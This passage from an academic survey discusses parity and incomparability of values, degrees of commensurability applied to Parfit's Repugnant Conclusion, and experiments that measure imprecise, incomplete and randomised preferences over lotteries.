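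Chang rejects this approach, arguing that how two items compare is a separate question from how to respond to them. She adds that defining "better" as what one must choose would make satisficing, the view that one may settle for less than the best, incoherent by definition. Rabinowicz replies with the example of a hotel manager who gives a poor family an ordinary room instead of the presidential suite. The suite is better as accommodation, but the room may be just as good as a shelter, so the manager can choose the room without preferring it in any respect in which it is worse.

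The model also assumes that there are facts about which preferences reason permits. In *Parity, Preference and Puzzlement*, Gert (2015) accepts that his ranges had serious formal problems and offers an improved interval model, but his main aim is to derive this model from a response-dependent account of practical rationality, which ties what is rational to how people respond to choices. He thinks this explains why we have a concept that fits Rabinowicz's orderings, and that his view, Rabinowicz's and Chang's support one another. If the improved model still gives each item one range and compares only the ends of the ranges, Gert must reject one of Chang's assumptions or accept her conclusion about the juices.

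### Choosing with permissible preferences

An agent who has adopted one of the permissible orderings can choose by it. The permissions don't determine which ordering to adopt, or what an agent who hasn't adopted one may choose. Rabinowicz suggests that an option is worth choosing if some permissible ordering ranks nothing above it. For complete orderings, this test is the same as E-admissibility, and it excludes plan C because every permissible ordering ranks A or B above C. Chang's own test is more lenient. An option passes if it is comparable with every alternative and worse than none, so C passes.

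Chang also thinks that permissions can depend on earlier choices. If the alternatives are equally good, one may choose either, whatever one chose before. If they are on a par, one may choose either only given certain assumptions about one's other choices. So a town that has chosen B over A+ is not permitted to then choose A over B. Thornley's policy has the same effect, but Chang treats the restriction as part of what parity is. She holds that if the alternatives are incomparable, reason gives no answer.

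### Degrees of commensurability

Permissible orderings may split evenly over two items or agree almost completely. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, propose a way to measure how far they agree. In the simplest version, the degree to which x approaches being better than y is the share of permissible orderings that rank x higher. If the share is just below 1, x is "almost better". For example, Einstein and Bach may be far from comparable as geniuses, while Einstein and Schumann are perhaps closer to comparable. Einstein was clearly a greater genius than the minor composer Salieri.

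Unlike "better", "almost better" isn't transitive. Suppose that three orderings of four populations are permissible:

| Ordering | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P3 | P2 | P1 | P4 |
| 2 | P2 | P1 | P4 | P3 |
| 3 | P1 | P4 | P3 | P2 |

Each population is above its predecessor in two of the three orderings, yet P1 is above P4 in all three. In longer sequences built the same way, the agreement at each step gets closer to unanimity, reaching 99% with 101 populations, and the first population is still better than the last.

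Hájek and Rabinowicz apply this to an argument that Derek Parfit discussed. In the argument, a population of people with excellent lives repeatedly becomes much larger while the lives become slightly worse. If each step is an improvement, a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than the original one. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that some steps make the population only almost better, which people easily mistake for better. Their reply works only if each complete ordering contains a threshold, a drop in quality that no increase in numbers can make up for. The location of this threshold differs between orderings.

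It is less clear what the share measures. In the park example, it isn't the probability that A+ is better than B, because the two are on a par and A+ is definitely not better. There is also no obvious way to calculate the share, and different methods give different results even though A+ and B stay the same. If A+ and B are the only plans, there are two strict orderings, one each way, so the share is 50%. With all five plans, the weights from 0.3 to 0.7 produce eight strict orderings, and A+ is above B in six, or 75%. Measuring the interval of weights instead gives 60%, and measuring the exchange rate w/(1 − w) gives 78%.

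Hájek and Rabinowicz allow orderings to have unequal weights, for instance because some balance the criteria more reasonably than others. They say that one should start from the value judgments one accepts and find weights that fit them, and that only the features shared by all suitable sets of weights matter. The exact percentages therefore don't matter. But because the weights are chosen to fit the judgments, they can't support those judgments, only show that they are consistent.

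In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) accept that degrees of incommensurability are a useful addition but doubt that they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without serious drawbacks. A related argument reaches the same conclusion from weaker assumptions. They argue that blocking this argument without making the degrees redundant requires giving great weight to avoiding inequality. A population might then not be worse than another of the same size in which everyone is better off.

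They also ask how one should choose when an option is almost better. It seems plausible that one ought to choose it if all but one of the permissible orderings rank it higher. But if two orderings out of three count as nearly all, someone who starts with P1 ought to exchange it for P2, P2 for P3 and P3 for P4. She ends up with a population that every permissible ordering ranks below P1. Unlike the town that swapped A+ for B and then B for A, she was obliged to make each exchange. Hájek and Rabinowicz could deny that near-agreement creates a duty, but they would then need to explain how the degrees affect what one should choose.

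## What experiments find about imprecise preferences

Suppose the town has built plan A, although it could have built B. An observer learns very little from this. The town may prefer A, or it may be indifferent and have had to build something. It may have left the plans unranked, or it may prefer B and have misread a report. It may even have wanted to leave the decision to chance and have tossed a coin in private. Further choices can rule out some of these explanations:

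| Why the town built A | What it picks from A+ and B | Would it pay for a coin toss between A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| It prefers A | A+ | No |
| It is indifferent | A+ | No |
| It prefers B and made a mistake | Usually B | No |
| It leaves the plans unranked | Either | Perhaps |
| It likes a mixture better than either plan | A mixture, if it can have one | Yes |

Offering a choice between A and B+ distinguishes the first two rows, because an indifferent town would switch to B+ and one that clearly prefers A would not. The last two rows are harder to tell apart. Someone who prefers a mixture has complete preferences, but someone who can't rank the plans may also toss a coin, just to settle the decision.

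Economists usually pay subjects according to their choices, so that careless answers cost them money. This is difficult when a subject can't rank two lotteries, because the experimenter still has to pay her somehow. If the experimenter tosses a coin to choose for her, subjects who like coin tosses also have a reason to say that they can't decide.

### Stated ranges

The simplest method is to ask people where they are unsure. In *On preference imprecision*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) used 33 lotteries and gave each subject a separate table for about half of them. The table for a lottery with a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17 listed sums from £17 to £35 in steps of 50 pence. In each row, the subject marked whether she was sure she preferred the lottery, sure she preferred the money, or not sure. She also had to name one point at which she would switch from the lottery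 to the money, and only that point affected her pay.

For the average lottery, 87% of the 79 subjects reported a range of sums about which they were unsure. Subjects lost nothing by reporting a range, but they probably did not invent the ranges to please the experimenters, because the widths varied sensibly. When a lottery was almost certain to pay one prize, the range covered about 15% of the distance between the best and worst prizes, and this rose to about 25% for lotteries far from certainty. The ranges were also stable. When subjects valued 14 of the lotteries again, the average range widened for seven and narrowed for seven, and the overall change was about 0.5%.

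A set of utility functions can explain why ranges shrink near certainty. If the functions differ in how much they penalise risk, each gives a lottery a different cash value, but these values are nearly equal when the lottery's outcome is almost certain. Linear ranges, which Manzini and Mariotti use, don't explain this so easily, because if every sum of money has a single score, so does every lottery over sums of money.

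When people stated a wider range for a lottery, their valuation of it, measured by their switch point, moved more on repetition. With the lotteries' features held fixed, each extra pound of width was associated with about 11 pence more movement.

Subjects' stated ranges did not predict violations of expected utility theory nearly as well. Many subjects made the switch that Kahneman and Tversky found, favouring the safer lottery only when the chances of winning were large. The share who favoured it fell from 79% to 31% as those chances shrank. Yet subjects with wide ranges were not generally more likely to switch, and Cubitt and colleagues found a link at only one of the four steps in that fall. This is evidence against explaining the switch by vagueness, as Manzini and Mariotti do with their constant threshold, although a stated range may not measure the same thing as their threshold.

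For 11 of the 33 lotteries, the average switch point also differed significantly from the average midpoint of the ranges, and for 10 of those it was lower. An adviser who replaced each range with its midpoint would therefore overvalue some lotteries.

### Asking the same question again

If a person's choices come from a distribution over utilities, repeating a question should reveal that distribution. But people may vary their answers because their tastes fluctuate, because they make mistakes, or because they prefer to vary them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tried to separate these causes by telling subjects about the repetition.

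In one experiment, 80 subjects chose between pairs of lotteries, with prizes in tokens worth five cents each. In some pairs one lottery was plainly better. Others were hard, such as equal chances of 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens against equal chances of 32, 45, 45 or 56. In the first part, each question came up three times, far apart and without warning, and 90% of subjects gave different answers to at least one question. Later, when the same question appeared three times in a row and subjects knew this in advance, 71% still varied their answers. In both parts, answers varied almost only on the hard questions.

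This pattern is hard to explain with Luce's rule, under which choice probabilities depend only on the size of the gap between two options. In one question, the first lottery paid 17 or 18 tokens with equal probability and the second always paid 17. The average gap was only half a token, but 94% of subjects gave the same answer every time. In a hard question with an average gap of 7.25 tokens, 39% varied their answers. Luce's rule fails in the same way for A+ and A in the park example.

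A model in which people draw a utility function at random explains this contrast, because every function that increases with money assigns the first of those lotteries a higher utility than 17 tokens for sure. The model explains the answers to consecutive questions only if people draw a new function within seconds, and Agranov and Ortoleva assume they don't. It also can't explain why 29% of subjects paid a token, at least once, to have the computer toss a coin between the two lotteries. Under any utility function, one of the lotteries is at least as good as the toss and costs nothing extra.

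Most of the subjects who varied their answers to consecutive questions said afterwards that they did so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. Only one round counted for payment, so varying their answers had the same effect as tossing a coin. In a shorter experiment with ten times the stakes, half the subjects still varied their answers. The same was true of 34% when choosing between payments at different times and 42% when choosing how to divide money among participants.

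Agranov and Ortoleva think that most subjects wanted to randomise, and illustrate this with a model in which a cautious person has a set of utility functions and judges a lottery by its lowest cash value under any of them, as in maximin. A mixture of two lotteries can have a higher minimum than either if the two do badly under different functions.

### How far the mixing goes

People might want to randomize between two options only in rare, carefully constructed cases. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this on 148 students in *Ranges of Randomization*. They used lists in which one option stayed the same and the other improved from row to row. In one list, the fixed option was an even chance of $20 or nothing, and the other was a guaranteed sum. In every row, subjects could take either option or choose the probability of getting each, in steps of 10%.

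A person who follows expected utility theory should mix in at most one row, where she is indifferent. But 72% of subjects mixed in more than one row of this list, and on average they mixed for all sums from $5.30 to $11.90. 21% never mixed in more than one row of any of the three lists. These answers fit the pattern the small-improvement argument describes, because raising the certain sum by a dollar often didn't make a subject take it outright.

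The ranges also limit which models can explain the behaviour. Of the subjects who mixed in this list, 73% still mixed when the certain sum was above $10, the average value of the lottery. Someone who dislikes risk should take the money there, so a set of utility functions that explains the mixing has to include some that favour risk. The cautious model cannot explain the mixing at all. Under the function that values the lottery least, a mixture of the lottery and a certain sum is worth no more than the better of the two, so mixing never raises the minimum above what the person could get by choosing one of them outright.

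Agranov and Ortoleva point out two remaining explanations. The subjects may have complete preferences but prefer a mixture to either option, which violates Independence. Or they may be unable to rank the options and mix them to settle the choice. When the same subjects had to pick one option in each row, most switched somewhere inside their range, which is consistent with both explanations.

Imprecise preferences may also explain some behaviour that experimenters usually discard as error. In ordinary lists, 51 of the subjects switched back and forth between the options at least once. This looks like carelessness, because one option only gets better down the list, but 45 of the 51 also had ranges in which they wanted to mix the two options.

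Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, questions whether people mix on purpose. An experiment designed to separate the explanations found that random variation in choice accounts for most mixtures, while preferences for mixing and incomplete preferences account for only a small proportion.

### Letting people decline to choose

In 2006 Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let subjects postpone a choice at a small cost. According to Cailloux and Destercke, Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed counting two options as incomparable when someone is willing to pay for the delay. This would separate incomparability from indifference, since an indifferent person gains nothing by waiting. In *Difficult Decisions* (2025), Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill object that people may also wait because they expect their preferences to change, like to keep their options open, or hope to work out what they want.

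Other experiments compare people who may defer a choice with people who must choose. Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, found that most subjects who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating rather than by choosing inconsistently. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of them better than a complete ranking did. Subjects who had to choose were less consistent, though the gap seemed to narrow during the experiment, as if they were learning their own preferences, which is the kind of learning that Halevy and colleagues worry about.

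Experiments need to give subjects a separate way to report indifference, because subjects who can only choose one option or defer can't express it. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which subjects could select several options from a menu. The choices of nearly 60% of them fitted one of three models with stable preferences, which allowed for indifference, incompleteness or both. The inferred preferences usually included some real indifference, so it would be a mistake to treat every failure to pick a single option as incompleteness.

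Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 online subjects to compare pairs of lotteries. For each pair, a subject could rank either lottery higher, rank them exactly the same, or say that she didn't know how she ranked them. The prizes depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day on a future date would be a verb. To give subjects a reason to answer carefully, the experimenters told them that an algorithm would learn from their answers and pick a lottery for them in a decision they would never see. The algorithm ignored "don't know" answers.

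Over 50 comparisons between lotteries, 39% of subjects answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3% of the total. Subjects reported indifference slightly more often, in 4.5% of comparisons, and almost always when the experimenters asked them to compare a lottery with itself. They took longest on the questions they answered with "don't know", which tended to involve lotteries that were far apart. Two nearly identical lotteries would be more likely to produce indifference.

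The experimenters also used the lotteries to test whether the imprecision came from beliefs or from tastes. One subject was certain that the chance of a verb was 40% but still couldn't rank 14 of the pairs. Among subjects who were certain of their probability, 36% reported some incompleteness, compared with 43% of those who weren't. When the experimenters replaced the word of the day with an event of known probability, the share of subjects reporting incompleteness hardly changed. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that imprecise tastes are the main cause. This supports representing preferences by a set of utility functions, since a single utility function with a set of probability distributions would rank every pair once the probability is known.

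Nielsen and Rigotti also asked the same questions without the last two answers. 95% of subjects reversed at least one preference, strictly preferring one lottery when they could decline and choosing the other when they couldn't. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as incompleteness that subjects don't report, or perhaps don't notice. But an independent 6% chance of reversing each of 50 answers would also produce at least one reversal in about 95% of people. The reversals clustered on the same questions to which other subjects answered "don't know", which is better evidence of incompleteness.

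People mix in half the rows of a list but say "don't know" in only 3% of comparisons, perhaps partly because the comparisons differed. Some of Nielsen and Rigotti's included a lottery that was better whatever happened. In a more complex and ambiguous version of their experiment, the share of subjects who reported incompleteness rose from 39% to 76%. The wording may also matter. In a 2020 experiment that Agranov and Ortoleva mention, subjects could say "I am not sure what to choose" and get either option with equal probability, but they seldom did.

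### Behaviour that no complete preference explains

Another method is to work out what everyone with complete preferences must do and look for people who don't do it. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, used bets on a ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of colours. Subjects could take the bet, take a lottery with a known chance of winning, or mix the two. Some mixed over a range of these chances, as an agent might if it had a set of probability distributions and couldn't rank options on which they disagreed. The experimenters then measured how much subjects would pay to mix, assuming that people with complete preferences who mixed over such a range would pay something for it.

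About half the subjects in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment behaved as a model with incomplete preferences predicts. They argue that mistakes, distorted probabilities and differences too small to notice can't explain the pattern, and in an earlier version of the paper they also rule out regret aversion.

Halevy and colleagues needed weaker assumptions. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and offered 30 Canadian dollars for a correct bet on which shape was larger. Everyone prefers winning to losing, so only beliefs could be imprecise. For each shape, a student could state a range of probabilities. If a randomly drawn lottery's chance of winning fell inside that range, she got either the lottery or the bet, with equal probability. She could also mix the two bets directly.

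Suppose she states a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes. If her preferences are complete, and if a mixture of two options that are each at least as good as a third is also at least as good as the third, her answers lead to a contradiction:

1. At 55%, she chose an even mixture of the lottery and the bet on the left shape over the lottery alone. Since her preferences are complete, she holds this mixture to be at least as good as a 55% chance of winning.
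2. The same is true of the mixture with the bet on the right shape.
3. So an even mixture of these two mixtures is also at least as good as a 55% chance.
4. But exactly one of the bets wins, so half of the combined mixture is worth 50% and the other half is worth 55%. Overall it gives a 52.5% chance of winning.
5. So she holds a 52.5% chance of winning to be at least as good as a 55% chance.

If her preferences are incomplete, the argument fails at its first step. Choosing the mixture doesn't show that she considers it at least as good as the other option, because she may not rank the two at all.

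The students gave single probabilities for both shapes in 59% of rounds, and in most of these they behaved exactly as expected utility theory requires. In the other 41%, they gave at least one range. Their answers in 43% of those rounds, or about one in six of all rounds, conflicted with every complete preference that meets these conditions. The conflicts were usually too large to be slips of a few percentage points, and excluding students who failed an easy question made little difference. Many students behaved like expected-utility maximisers in some rounds and not in others, so a person's preferences may be complete for some pairs and incomplete for others.

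One in six is a cautious estimate of incompleteness, because someone who can't rank the bets may still give answers that a complete preference would allow. The result also depends on people treating each decision separately. Someone who considered the combined effect of all her answers to a question about one shape would do better to state a single probability, so such reasoning would hide incompleteness rather than create it.

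### Answers that depend on the question

All these methods assume that people have an attitude to measure, even if it is incomplete. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this in 1988 with an experiment that Cailloux and Destercke describe. One programme would clean up a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it up partly for $250,000. When 104 subjects chose between them, 48% picked the full clean-up.

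Another 170 subjects filled in a missing value so that the two programmes would be equally good. If a subject writes that a partial clean-up would be as good as the full one at $400,000, she must prefer the partial clean-up at $250,000. Only 12% favoured the full clean-up by this method. The share of people who think removing the rest of the pollution is worth at least $500,000 a year is therefore 48% or 12%, depending on the method. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

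Tversky and his colleagues had predicted that the more prominent criterion, here pollution, would count for more when people choose than when they match values. If the weight is unsettled, each procedure could push people towards a different part of the set of weights, which could produce this difference. Random noise around a fixed weight would not explain it, because noise has no consistent direction.

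This is a problem for putting probabilities on the town's weight w. A distribution estimated from matching answers could predict the town's votes badly, even if the planners collected a lot of data. Finding a break-even point is also a matching task, and it is how tea, coffee and cocoa got their scores. An adviser could ask in both ways and keep every weight that either method supports. The resulting set would be wider but would depend less on the procedure.

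### Values that people refuse to trade

When asked how much money would justify the extinction of a species, some people answer that no amount would. In a 1997 paper, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called such values protected values. They argued that these values come from rules about acts and not from a concern with results, so the quantities involved should make little difference. For example, destroying one species would be as wrong as destroying a hundred. If so, "forbidden" would describe these people's attitudes better than any finite score, as with the absolute prohibitions discussed earlier.

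Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin tested this in 2007 by asking about trade-offs in two ways. One reproduced the earlier finding that people with protected values respond less to quantities than other people do, but with the other they responded more. Bartels and Medin suggest that the result depends on where the question directs attention. Someone with a protected value who thinks about the act of destroying a species may refuse whatever the numbers are, but one who thinks about how many species will survive may care more about each species than a person without the protected value does.

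A refusal to name a price is therefore weak evidence that someone gives a value absolute priority. A person who would accept losing two species to save twenty, but not losing eighteen, is weighing consequences, even if she has said she never would. Deontic terms record what she says about the act but leave out where between two and eighteen she draws the line. A range or a set of utility functions could represent that line, though the numbers might have to change when the question directs her attention to the act.
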